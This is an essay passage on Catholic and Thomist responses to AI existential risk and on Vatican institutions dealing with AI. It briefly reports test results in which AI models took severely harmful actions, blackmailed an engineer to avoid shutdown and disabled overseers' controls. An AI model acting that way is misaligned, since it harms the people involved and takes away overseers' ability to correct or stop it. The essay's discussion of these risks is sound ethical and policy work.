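If an AI system were a person, it might be wrong to keep control of it by confining it, deceiving it in tests or deleting it. Augros remarked to the National Catholic Register that if AIs had souls, "we should talk about baptizing them". He denies that they do because, according to *Our Coming AI Dominion*, knowing is an act that stays within the knower, whereas a machine consists of parts that push one another and has no single self in which such an act could take place. The Dominican Anselm Ramelow similarly argued in a 2024 lecture at the Dominican House of Studies that machines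 lack the being, consciousness and unity that a person needs.

A Thomist can therefore shut down a suspicious system without worrying about wronging it, which is an advantage in an emergency. Some sympathetic readers of Feser's blog were less sure. One suggested that God could give a rational soul to a body that people had assembled, since parents already bring about new human beings by natural means. Others answered that a machine is an artifact and not a natural substance, so whatever received a soul would no longer be a machine. That seems a good answer in principle, but it gives an engineer no way to distinguish a machine from something that has received a soul.

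It also matters whether anyone can teach a machine to be good. Green hopes religious traditions of moral formation might help. In Aquinas's view, a virtue is a settled disposition to choose well, and choosing requires reason and will. Pakaluk adds that someone who discovers a contradiction in his deepest beliefs may feel ashamed and change his life. An AI has no community before which it could be ashamed, and no character, life story or natural purpose, only the "operational goal of predicting the next token" (the next fragment of text). So although it can be trained, it cannot be refuted in Pakaluk's sense.

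Aquinas allows for something short of virtue in animals, which people can train to act in one way rather than another (I-II, question 50, article 3). He says the result can be called a habit in a loose sense, but it is incomplete because the animal cannot decide whether to use it. This reasonably describes what developers achieve when they train a model to behave well, and it does not imply that the training is useless. In a recreation of one of the incidents, Anthropic found that the worst model was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that the researchers had kept out of the training.

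The Thomist doubt concerns how a model will behave in situations its training did not cover. An honest person understands what is wrong with lying and can apply that understanding to a new kind of lie. A model without understanding has only what carries over from its training, and its developers can't be sure how much that is. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits. Its engineers want secure test environments and independent monitoring as well as better training. A Thomist has reason to want the same, and would still want it if a model passed every test.

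## What other objections do Catholics raise, and how are they answered?

A Catholic can accept that a machine without an intellect might escape human control and still see no reason to fear that it will end the human race. Christians believe that God governs history and that it will end when Christ returns. If so, it seems that no computer can end it first.

### Would God allow it?

Hurd, the columnist who calls himself an AI doomer, may have had a similar objection in mind when he wrote that, as a person of faith, he was not sure he could call the threat total. A former Catholic made the objection much more fully in a comment on an essay by the Catholic priest Peter Wygnanski.

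Wygnanski is private secretary to the Bishop of East Anglia, in England, and has a background in electronic engineering. He is writing a doctorate at Durham University on AI and how Christians can respond to it, according to the Diocese of East Anglia's *Fr Peter Wygnanski Discusses AI Encyclical* (2026). Under the name Peter Wyg, he posted *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* (2022) on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. ("Anthropogenic" means caused by people.) The post contains his article *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, which he had written for a Catholic publication.

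The commenter argued from the creeds, which teach that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. St Paul writes that some people will still be alive to meet him, and Christ promised that "the gates of Hades" would not prevail against his Church. The commenter concluded that there must be living people, and a Church, when Christ returns, and could not see how anyone could accept that humanity might go extinct before then and remain a Christian.

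Wygnanski had answered a milder version of this objection in the article. The Psalms promise that the righteous will live in the land forever, and Jesus told his followers not to worry about tomorrow. But Christians also know that sensible choices help people live longer, and they do not trust God any less for making them. Wygnanski applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. Earlier generations could do almost nothing about humanity's survival, so they could only trust God. Since the first atomic test in July 1945, humanity has been able to destroy itself, so trust must now come with responsibility.

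He adds that nobody had this power while Christian doctrine was taking shape, so theologians have to think it through now. He appeals to John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal who held that doctrine can develop as long as its principles stay the same. Wygnanski acknowledges that Aquinas thought a universe without human beings was impossible.

In the boldest part of the article, Wygnanski follows the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and his colleagues, who argue that God has not fixed the date of the end of the world and that it depends partly on what people do. They argue from texts such as those of Justin Martyr, who wrote in the second century that God was delaying the destruction of the world for the sake of the Christians in it, and Tertullian, who said a little later that Christians prayed for the end to be delayed. Wygnanski reasons that humanity might waste the life God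 meant for it, just as one person can, and that its extinction would then be the work of human beings and not of God. He thinks it presumptuous to expect Christ to return just in time, as though the end of the world were "history's safety net in case of man-made calamity".

This doesn't follow as easily as he suggests. If the date can move, Christ could return before the last people die, and the Creed would still be true. When the commenter pressed him, Wygnanski replied that theologians have long explained how individuals can fail despite God's hopes for them, and that people of profound faith still look both ways before crossing the road. The commenter answered that some individuals will be lost according to scripture, which contains no similar statement about the species. Wygnanski's analogy does not account for this difference.

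A Catholic can answer the objection without settling the date, because the promise guarantees only that someone will be alive when Christ returns. That is compatible with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone first, or with a tyranny that lasts until that day. A promised outcome also does not excuse anyone from working for it. In the Acts of the Apostles, Paul assures everyone on a ship in a storm that no one will die, but a few verses later he warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay aboard. Aquinas likewise taught that God governs the world through the actions of creatures (Summa Theologiae I, question 22, article 3), and these include people's efforts to protect themselves.

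Similarly, the philosopher Stefan Riedener observes in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021) that Christians who believe in providence still check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. He also doubts that scripture promises human survival. After the flood, God promised never again to destroy all life by water, but that promise does not rule out other means. The Book of Revelation describes the nations gathering for war just before the earth and the heavens disappear.

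Popes have also written as if human self-destruction were possible. Benedict XVI wrote in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Francis repeated the phrase in *Laudato Si'* (2015), just after saying that human freedom can lead to growth and love or to mutual destruction. Both were discussing the care of creation, and Benedict meant moral decay as well as physical ruin, so neither sentence is a teaching about AI. But it would be odd to give the Church this task if God had already made self-destruction impossible.

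The closest precedent is Catholic teaching on nuclear weapons. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII warned that an accident could start a nuclear war and called for a ban on the weapons. Two years later the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. In 1983 the American bishops wrote that theirs was the first generation since Genesis able to destroy God's creation. None of them told Catholics to rely on providence to prevent a nuclear war.

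The precedent refutes the claim that faith forbids such fears. It is weaker evidence that this particular fear is sound, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, whereas the effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known by 1963.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Eric Sammons, editor of the conservative American Catholic magazine Crisis, promises his listeners that machines will never rise up against humanity. His main reason is that they have no desires. In the podcast episode *The Coming AI Apocalypse Isn't What You Think*, Sammons (2026) calls the fear of a takeover "a distraction" from five dangers he considers real. AI may destroy jobs in nearly every industry at once and leave people unable to tell a real video from a fake one. Chatbots that always agree may make debate impossible. AI companions may leave people unable to love one another, and implants may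 let outsiders control their brains.

Sammons's complaint that worrying about a takeover wastes time holds only if he is right to guarantee that machines cannot take over. He thinks that public discussion of lost jobs will help, and discussion of a takeover could presumably help in the same way.

His own list also includes ways humanity could end. He imagines Russia launching a nuclear strike because of forged evidence of an American attack. He thinks AI companions could end the human race if people stopped forming couples and having children. He also grants that someone could program an AI to take over a country, though he calls this a human problem. So he objects more to one account of how catastrophe might happen than to talk of catastrophe.

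Jessica Sun, a former software engineer who has begun the process of joining a Catholic religious order, objects from the political left. In *Pope Leo, artificial intelligence and Catholic social teaching*, written for Pax Christi USA, a Catholic peace organization, Sun (2026) draws attention to mistreated data workers, surveillance, and AI weapons that Israel has used in Gaza. She quotes a guide's accusation that people who worry about superintelligence ignore "Current harm. Real workers." The guide also accuses longtermists, who give moral priority to the far future, of ignoring people who are dying now.

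Some of her case rests on a mistake about what AI can do. She says a June 2025 report from Apple proved that systems like ChatGPT will never be capable of intelligence, and she quotes a claim that they consistently fail at multi-step reasoning. The report proved nothing about future systems, and the claim was well out of date when she published it in September 2026.

Her moral objection does not depend on that claim, and in its strongest form it would trouble even someone who thought extinction quite likely. Money, political attention and seats at meetings are limited. Talk of immensely powerful machines helps the companies selling them, while the workers who label violent images have nobody to publicize their troubles. Sun quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who complained that the Vatican could have worked with exploited data workers on AI but chose Anthropic instead.

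Most of the Catholics who fear catastrophe treat it together with present harm and rank neither above the other. Hurd quotes Francis's reminder that the lives of today's poor are brief and "cannot keep on waiting", and he attacks effective altruists for amassing wealth to build a utopia instead of relieving present suffering. In his appeal to the pope in Compact, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute supports his warning about superintelligence by citing an autonomous weapon that killed a civilian and chatbots that have prodded users into psychosis and suicide. When asked for policies, Green began with protecting children. Camosy's "months, not years" implies that some things must come first, but he did not say that workers or the poor should wait.

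Riedener comes closest to a ranking when he writes that his argument gives Christians strong reasons to donate to the reduction of existential risk "rather than, say, disaster relief". He knows that Aquinas thought charity should favour those closest to us, and that Jesus told the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a wounded man he came across on the road. But in his view, people who avoid destroying humanity are refraining from a grave wrong rather than doing charity, and distance in time doesn't excuse a wrong. A man who buries poison that will reach a village well in a thousand years does as much wrong as one whose poison will reach it next month, and neither can make up for it by giving to the poor.

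This is a good argument about the people who bury the poison. By the same reasoning, a company should not release a dangerous system and a government should not license one. But a parishioner who gives her spare money to a food bank has endangered nobody, and it is hard to see why she should send it to AI researchers instead. Riedener avoids the problem by asking what humanity as a whole ought to do, which leaves open what any individual Catholic ought to do. The distraction objection therefore has some force when a diocese is deciding how to spend its money, but very little against a demand that AI companies take more care.

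The two concerns also often lead to the same policies. Sun recommends a bill in the US Congress that would halt new data centres until the country has strong safeguards. She says these safeguards would protect working families, privacy and "the future of humanity". But a law that covered only the most powerful models might do nothing about a cheap chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself.

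### Is it a rival religion?

In the American Catholic magazine Commonweal, Kevin Gallagher compares Silicon Valley's beliefs about superintelligence with the gnostic doctrines that early Christian theologians fought. His article is about *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, which the International Theological Commission published in March 2026. The document criticizes transhumanism, as well as posthumanism, which proposes to leave the human race behind for some superior form of existence.

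Gallagher thinks the Commission may have underestimated how religious these movements are. Their followers await the coming of superintelligence and discipline their daily habits almost as monks do. Some fear a "basilisk", a future AI that would resurrect people who had not worked hard enough to create it and punish them forever. He cites Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* for evidence that many influential people in the industry really believe what they say.

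People who fear superintelligence might seem to share this creed with people who long for it, since both expect machines to surpass humanity. Gallagher writes that the Commission rejects this expectation because machines cannot replicate what is important about human beings. On his reading, human obsolescence is "an intellectual error to be avoided", and the danger is that people will come to believe in it. Sun's guide goes further and lists alignment research among the practices of the new faith.

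A Catholic can accept what Gallagher says about human worth and still fear extinction, because humanity could die out without becoming obsolete, as it would if a plague killed everyone. Gallagher's reading of the Vatican's documents also leaves room for this fear. He notes that the Commission and *Antiqua et Nova* both return to the worry that people will lose control over their own development and destiny, and the Commission briefly mentions that AGI might escape human control.

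Whether a belief began in something like a religion has little to do with whether it is true. People have worshipped volcanoes, for example, and volcanoes are dangerous. Catholics themselves believe that the world will end, so they can hardly dismiss another belief for including an end of the world. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on the effective altruism forum, compares the philosopher Toby Ord's warnings about AI to those of some evangelicals rather than to those of climate scientists. But it also concludes that AI poses a real risk once the religious narratives are set aside, and gives the example that AI might make climate change harder to deal with.

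The origin of a belief does matter when the evidence for it is testimony. Sanders, for example, attributed his 40% figure to surveys of AI engineers. If those engineers picked up their expectations from a subculture that talks constantly about the apocalypse, the surveys are better evidence about the subculture than about AI. This is less of a problem for experiments, because a model that disables its overseers' controls does so whatever the researchers believe. Benanti also notes that the fear is not confined to one subculture.

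Sammons has a cleverer version of the point about origins. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learned from invented company emails that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Sammons says the model had been trained on many stories about AI systems that protect themselves, recognized this as another, and continued it. He may well be right, but if the emails had been real, a real man would have received the threat, so a model that acts out such stories is dangerous, at least when it can send email.

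Religious devotion to AI may even increase the danger, because someone who thinks he is building a god or bringing about a paradise may take risks that an ordinary manufacturer would refuse. Hurd mentions Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who founded a church for the worship of "a Godhead based on AI". The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, and warns that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it seems to speak.

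### Prudence and an unknown chance

Nobody knows how likely it is that AI will end humanity. Many effective altruists deal with this by multiplying probabilities by stakes. In Riedener's example, humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, which makes 10¹⁷ future people. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save, on average, 10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹, or a billion, lives. Almost no other use of a person's money would do as much good, even if the probability were little more than a guess.

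Catholic moral theologians usually start instead from cases such as the old example of a hunter who sees something move in the bushes and cannot tell whether it is a deer or a man. He may not shoot until he knows it is not a man. He doesn't need to estimate the probability that it is a man or put a value on the man's life. John Paul II reasoned similarly about embryos in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), where he held that the mere probability that a person is present is enough to forbid killing.

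Francis extended this kind of reasoning to large projects when he endorsed the precautionary principle in *Laudato Si'*. He says that if objective information suggests a project may do serious and irreversible damage, people should halt or change it even without conclusive proof, and its promoters must show that it is safe. He was writing about the environment, but Benanti demands much the same for superintelligence. When Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017, he mentioned the risk of an accidental detonation without saying how large he thought it was.

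Caution of this kind has limits, or nobody could do anything. Aquinas discusses these limits under the virtue of prudence (II-II, question 49, article 8). He says people should guard against evils that happen often enough for reason to grasp. Other evils happen rarely and by chance. Because these are infinite in number, nobody can guard against them all, though a prudent person can prepare to suffer less from them.

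Aquinas excuses people for chance evils because they cannot foresee them. An AI catastrophe might seem to be such an evil because none has ever happened, but people have described in some detail how control might fail, and they have watched models do some of these things in tests. A developer who has read those reports could not plausibly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

Riedener also uses double effect, a principle Aquinas introduced to explain killing in self-defence. Under this principle, a person may cause a harm she foresees but does not intend only if the good she seeks is proportionate to the harm and there is no less harmful way to achieve it. Riedener thinks that reckless development of AI fails this test, because safety research and international agreements would reduce the danger while preserving most of the benefit. He adds that building something we could not control,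 and dying of it, would be an enormous act of pride, the sin of reaching for a power that belongs to God.

The number of future people matters much less on this approach. A developer who ignores the danger does wrong because he is careless with the lives of others, and this would be true even if the world were going to end next century anyway. Some acts are also forbidden even if they would prevent a catastrophe. Riedener notes that a utilitarian might have to kill an innocent scientist if that reduced the risk enough, whereas Aquinas would forbid it whatever the numbers. Wygnanski is closer to the effective altruists about the future. He wonders whether God meant it literally when he promised Abraham as many descendants as there are stars, and he wants Catholics to learn to love the trillions who may come.

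Riedener's Thomist approach still involves something like multiplication, though. Aquinas says that a harmful consequence that follows only by accident and seldom does not make an action worse. Riedener disagrees, since it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they hit someone below only one time in twenty. He thinks Thomists should weigh harms by something like their expected value. But then the 10¹⁷ future people may again outweigh everything else. To avoid this, a Thomist would have to explain why people who may never exist count for less. Riedener only hints at an explanation when he suggests that Christian charity is more about making people happy than about creating happy people.

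Prudence also doesn't provide a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-twenty chance of killing a passer-by is clearly too high, and a one-in-a-trillion chance is clearly negligible, but Aquinas doesn't say where the limit lies between them. Catholics who agree on every principle could still disagree about whether to delay a new AI model for a month or for twenty years, particularly if the model might help cure diseases during that time.

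The hunter also has an easier choice than an AI company, because lowering his gun is enough to keep the man in the bushes safe. A company can't excuse its own recklessness by pointing to its rivals', but in the prisoner's dilemma that Camosy described, stopping alone may protect nobody. John XXIII faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, and he asked all the countries that had them to reduce their stockpiles at the same time, under a system that would let each check on the others.

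## What access do these writers have to Church institutions?

None of the six Catholic writers discussed above runs a Vatican department, so they have to persuade people who do before their arguments for caution can affect the Church.

Some of these writers have much more access to Church institutions than others. Green belongs to a research group that a Vatican office invited to study AI, and Benanti is a member of a papal academy. Baggot teaches at pontifical universities in Rome. Camosy and Hurd have spoken on the subject in the press.

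### The AI Research Group

Around 2018 Pope Francis began asking senior officials how the Church should respond to AI, according to Straus (2026) in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?*. Francis wanted to know who was building AI, who was studying it and where people were thinking seriously about its ethics. He relied in part on Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop at the Vatican's council for culture, which later became part of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Tighe looked for answers beyond Rome and visited the University of Notre Dame and Santa Clara, where Green works.

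The AI Research Group grew out of those visits. It formed in March 2020, according to CEME's *Encountering Artificial Intelligence edited by Gaudet et al*, a review of the group's first book. Its members are North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists, and it works for the culture dicastery's Centre for Digital Culture, which Tighe founded. Green and his colleague David DeCosse took part at the centre's invitation, according to Santa Clara University's *How Should Faith Encounter AI?* Green therefore didn't have to lobby for access, but the Vatican had asked the group to study AI in general and can ignore its recommendations.

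The group's first book was *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues. The Journal of Moral Theology, which published it, describes it as a study of how current AI applications affect human relationships. It also discusses personhood, consciousness and the relationships people might have with "even the most advanced AI". The description doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and none of them is among the book's ten keywords, which include "encounter", "relationship" and "technocratic paradigm". These were evidently not the book's main subjects, though it may touch on them somewhere in its roughly 260 pages.

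*Antiqua et Nova* referred readers to the book in a footnote thirteen months after it was published. This is the clearest case of a Church document pointing to work that these writers contributed to. Tighe is secretary of the culture dicastery, one of the two dicasteries that issued the note.

The second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Green co-wrote, came out shortly before April 2026. He told Straus that its central question is whether people will keep making choices or AI will make them all for us. He said almost nobody was discussing this when the group began work two years earlier. The book covers lost jobs, government surveillance, and what happens inside a person who concludes that AI is better than she is and stops trying to make her own decisions. Green expects AI to become "superhumanly manipulative" at some point, and he wants a rule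 requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

This is a passive loss of control that happens one person at a time. It is relevant to the larger danger because people used to letting a machine decide would find it hard to refuse when a government or company proposed to hand over something important. But it is closer to Benanti's concern than to the fear of extinction that Green has written about since 2016. In the interview he mentions neither extinction nor a system that resists being switched off. His best connection to the Vatican is thus through a group that has mostly published on other subjects. His co-authors may not share his worry about extinction, or the group may have thought a Vatican office for culture would have more use for a book about relationships and freedom.

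### A letter for the pope

John-Clark Levin went to Rome on his own initiative to study solely AGI. He is a research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, futurist Ray Kurzweil's laboratory, and he also has Catholic connections. The future Pope Leo, then head of the Augustinian order, twice visited his high school. Soon after Leo's election in May 2025, Levin attended an AI ethics conference at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and met people there who shared his concern. He then began to assemble a network of about three dozen people, which meets online and he half-jokingly calls the "AI Avengers". He told Hart that the people at home in both Catholicism and AI safety "could probably fit in an elevator".

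Levin's request was fairly modest. He asked the Vatican to accept that AGI is possible and may come soon, and to hold a formal scientific consultation on it. Experts from around the world would inform the pope, probably through the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or its sister academy for the social sciences, as they had on climate change under Francis. Levin insisted that a consultation on AI in general would not be enough. He said that treating AGI as one topic within AI would be like trying to understand the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning thread.

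He also said he was not proposing any "theological innovations", and the request does avoid the question of whether machines understand anything. Scientists could advise the pope on what AI systems may soon be able to do, and how people might lose control of them, without answering that question, so even a strict Thomist could take part.

Levin returned in November 2025 for the Builders AI Forum at the Pontifical Gregorian University. Participants included Catholic AI companies, investors and researchers, according to Zeale's *Pope Leo to AI forum* (2025). The official workshops covered subjects such as healthcare, education and robotics, so Levin arranged two events of his own, a dinner and a seminar on AGI. More people wanted to attend the dinner than the venue could hold, and the interest among clergy surprised him. Leo sent the forum a message about human dignity and the common good that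 did not mention AGI. Referring to the forum rather than Levin's campaign, Baggot told Hart that the pope was "aware of our work and encourages us in that work".

Someone at the seminar offered Levin a spare place at a group audience with the pope later that week. He hoped for a few words with Leo and took a one-page letter in case. The letter praised what Leo had already done about AI, asked for the consultation on AGI and offered help from people who work on the subject. But the Vatican merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, so Levin had no chance to talk with the pope. He followed protocol and gave the letter to one of the pope's secretaries, expecting no more than a form reply.

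We can't infer much about Leo's views from the episode, since he may never have seen the letter. Levin was more encouraged by his other meetings. He said that everyone he had talked to directly at the Vatican had been receptive, and that nobody had told him AGI was impossible. This is some evidence of openness, because they could easily have rejected the idea on Thomist grounds. But it is Levin's own account, and Vatican officials are often diplomats, who can listen politely to a proposal they have no intention of adopting.

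When the encyclical came out in May 2026, Levin discussed it as a podcast guest in ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, is not a Catholic body, but it has staff who work on outreach to religious groups. Two of them, Brian Boyd and William Jones, made the institute's case to the pope in Compact.

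Three of the six Catholic writers have used platforms that the institute runs or helps fund. It published Green's profile and his 2024 essay on the five values, and it interviewed Baggot about superintelligence on its podcast. Benanti signed its statement and then explained his reasons in Transformer, which is published by Tarbell, a journalism organization the institute funds. The main account of Levin's campaign is also connected to the institute, since Hart wrote it while holding a Tarbell fellowship.

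This affects who gets heard, though I don't think it means that the institute gave anyone their ideas. Green was writing about extinction and Benanti was thinking about control before either worked with it on the projects described here, and Baggot kept to his own concerns even when he spoke alongside its staff. A theologian in Manila or Kraków who had the same worry, but no contact with an American campaign, would be much harder to find. So would one who had studied the arguments about AGI and thought them poor, since the institute has little reason to give that person a podcast. The number of Catholic voices heard on the subject therefore depends partly on how hard the institute has looked for them.

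### Advisers, academies and executives

Newspapers often call Benanti the pope's AI adviser, but his formal positions are easier to establish than his influence. Vatican City State's account of a talk he gave describes him as a professor at the Gregorian and a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's think tank on bioethics. Membership gives him colleagues in the Vatican and officials a reason to talk to him, but no vote on what the pope teaches. Months into Leo's papacy, Levin and other people in Catholic AI circles told Hart they still could not tell whom the pope trusted most on AI, so outsiders should be careful about assuming it was Benanti.

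The papal academies can hold conferences, publish statements and give advice, and several of them have taken up AI. The Academy for Life worked with IBM and Microsoft on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles. In *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference*, McLellan (2024) reported that an executive of Google's parent company asked "Why do we need AGI?" at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in May 2024. Levin, who hoped this academy would study the subject, began his campaign a year later. No consultation had followed by then.

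In October 2025 the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences and Notre Dame Law School held two days of discussion on AI, peace and social justice, according to Arc's *Pope Leo's AI Moment*. In early 2026 the Pontifical Academy of Theology quietly set up an observatory on digital technologies, according to *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, a report on the website of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops.

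A gathering in July 2026 came closer to addressing existential risk. The Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, which ended with the signing of a declaration titled "Humanity at the Threshold" (noted briefly in Religion Watch's *On/File*, 2026). Pairing these subjects was natural for the Church, which has taught about nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A Vatican official would not need to have heard of recursive self-improvement to know why a machine should not be able to start a nuclear war.

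Technology companies have had access for longer than any of these writers, and often at a higher level. About ten years ago, a group of leading Silicon Valley executives met senior Catholic officials in the private library of a religious order in central Rome, according to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*. Tighe, the priest in the title, became a link between the two sides. This seems to have started the meetings usually called the Minerva Dialogues. *Pope Leo launches an AI commission* (Gioino, 2026) mentions years of private meetings with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco.

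The companies also appear in public. USCCB's *Pope*, a report on Leo's message to participants in a June 2025 conference on AI in Rome, lists Benanti and a senior official of the Secretariat of State as speakers, along with representatives of Google, IBM, Anthropic and Palantir. The Vatican arranged for Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to join the pope for the release of *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Levin had hoped to speak briefly with Leo but had not been able to.

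Levin told Hart that he wanted the Vatican to think about AGI for itself before the big companies, which he said were flooding in to press their own priorities, talked it into a more relaxed view. Hart found this credible but hard to verify, since the meetings are private. Company representatives may not always reassure their hosts, though. Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in June 2026, less than a month after the encyclical's release. Vatican officials might take such a warning more seriously from a company that stands to lose money by it than from a campaigner. Either way, the companies have the advantage of familiarity, since officials know them and what they want to talk about.

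### The commission on AI

The many offices and academies working on AI needed coordination. In *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Journal of Moral Theology, Tighe hoped that the Secretariat of State, in many ways the Holy See's central policy office, would bring them together. Leo instead approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, shared by several dicasteries, in a decision dated 12 May 2026 and made public four days later.

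Seven bodies send representatives, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*. Four are dicasteries:

- Promoting Integral Human Development, which coordinates the commission for its first year
- the Doctrine of the Faith
- Culture and Education
- Communication

The other three are the papal academies for life, for the sciences and for the social sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which administers Vatican City, take part only as observers.

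The founding decision makes the coordinating dicastery responsible for helping members cooperate and share information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. The dicastery adds that the commission will stay in touch with experts, support local churches and help to keep "a watchful eye" on the dangers mentioned in *Magnifica Humanitas*, so it matters a good deal which dangers the encyclical mentions. The mandate does not allow the commission to define doctrine or tell companies what to build. Gioino reasonably concludes that the commission is more a way of coordinating what the Church says than a regulator.

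The commission first met on 17 June 2026. Cardinal Michael Czerny, its coordinator, opened by pointing to AI's unprecedented speed of development and its effects on human dignity. The members discussed mapping existing projects, collecting themes from each institution and writing guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). Six months later, Czerny said they were only just getting started. They were meeting about once a month, planning a website and preparing guidelines that would also help dioceses, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026).

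That pace is reasonable for deciding how a parish should use a chatbot, but Camosy said in the summer that people probably had months, not years, to act. If he is right, the commission has already spent much of that time getting organized.

None of Green, Baggot, Benanti, Camosy, Sanders and Hurd is publicly known to sit on the commission or advise it formally. The Vatican's announcement names the member institutions but not their representatives, so one of the six could still turn out to be a representative. Benanti belongs to an academy that has a representative, but that person may be someone else. Green has a more definite connection through Tighe, the bishop whose travels led to the AI Research Group. According to Vatican City State, Tighe is a member of the commission, where the Holy See's offices share information about AI. Green can presumably get a message to Tighe more reliably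 than Levin could get one to the pope.

The commission's guidelines may eventually reach the United States through the American bishops. Unlike the commission, the bishops can also lobby Congress as citizens of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Green and Camosy both work at American Catholic universities and would be obvious people for the bishops to consult, but neither is known to have a post advising them on AI. The campaigns described here have concentrated on Rome.

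### Has the Vatican held a consultation on AGI?

The event closest to Levin's consultation was a dialogue on the future of AI on 30 October 2026, for which the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute brought scientists to the Vatican. The dialogue gave the new commission a chance to talk to outside experts, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

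The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the day in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). Before seeing the pope, the visitors held a small private meeting at which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Valérie Pisano spoke. Tegmark recommended what the commission might put forward. Marcus spoke next and agreed with many of his recommendations, and with Russell's view that the industry's present course is "untenable".

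The visitors made clear at the Vatican that their concerns went beyond jobs and deepfakes. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes Russell as saying that the leading developers admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed in building superhuman machines. Members of the commission took part in the dialogue. Leo then told the visitors that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He called for international institutions with independent oversight, which he thought might be the most urgent need.

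A year earlier, Levin had handed his letter to a secretary. But the people who now spoke to the commission about extinction were mostly secular scientists, and none of the six Catholic writers appears in these accounts of the day. Benanti may have helped make the discussion possible, since he had drafted the Rome appeal with Russell and Tegmark in 2025, but nobody has publicly credited him.

The October meeting still wasn't what Levin had asked for. It lasted a day, it covered AI in general, and one of its two organizers was already campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence. Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models, added some variety. But a scientific consultation on AGI would also need to include detailed testimony from researchers who think AGI is far off or that people will be able to control it. Otherwise the pope would learn what one side believes but couldn't judge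 how strong its case is.

The two academies Levin had in mind have a model for such an inquiry in their recent series of summits on climate resilience. Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (24 September 2026)*, praised the series, which they had held over the previous two years with scientific partners from many countries. He also listed dangers from AI, including surveillance, manipulation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. As of early December 2026, neither academy had announced a comparable series on AGI.

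This is not a refusal, since Levin himself told Hart that even if he completely won Leo over, it would be "a long runway" before a consultation could begin. He also thought the danger might be only several years away, and one of those years has now passed.

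## How much of their concern has entered Church teaching?

The pope and Vatican bodies have not held the consultation on AGI that Levin wanted, but they can teach about a danger without one. Since January 2025 they have published three long documents on AI or the human future, which differ greatly in how they discuss the possibility that people will lose control of AI.

A Church document may simply mention a danger, argue that the danger is real by explaining how it could come about, or ask somebody to do something or stop doing something because of it. A bishop can name a danger in a list and never return to it. A pope can ask for slower AI development because he is worried about unemployment, which would please someone who fears extinction but would not mean that the pope fears it too.

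None of these tests shows who brought the concern into Church teaching. Popes worried about technology escaping human control long before Green or Camosy wrote about AI. John Paul II thought that humanity "seems ever to be under threat from what it produces", and Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* that people face their own growing power without the means to control it. When a Vatican text from 2026 mentions losing control, the concern more likely came from the popes than from Green or Camosy.

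### Existential risk in a chapter on war

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two dicasteries issued in January 2025, has the plainest mention of "existential risk", in paragraph 101 of its part on AI and warfare. After discussing autonomous weapons, the dicasteries say it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, they write, some AI researchers fear that the technology could act in ways that threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". They add that this danger "demands serious attention".

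The passage describes technology that acts, although the same document denies that AI can think. In a footnote near the beginning, the dicasteries reconcile the two by explaining that their words for what AI does are figurative and are not meant to treat the machine as a person. An official Vatican text therefore already combines the two beliefs that seemed to conflict, and the dicasteries evidently saw no need to defend the combination.

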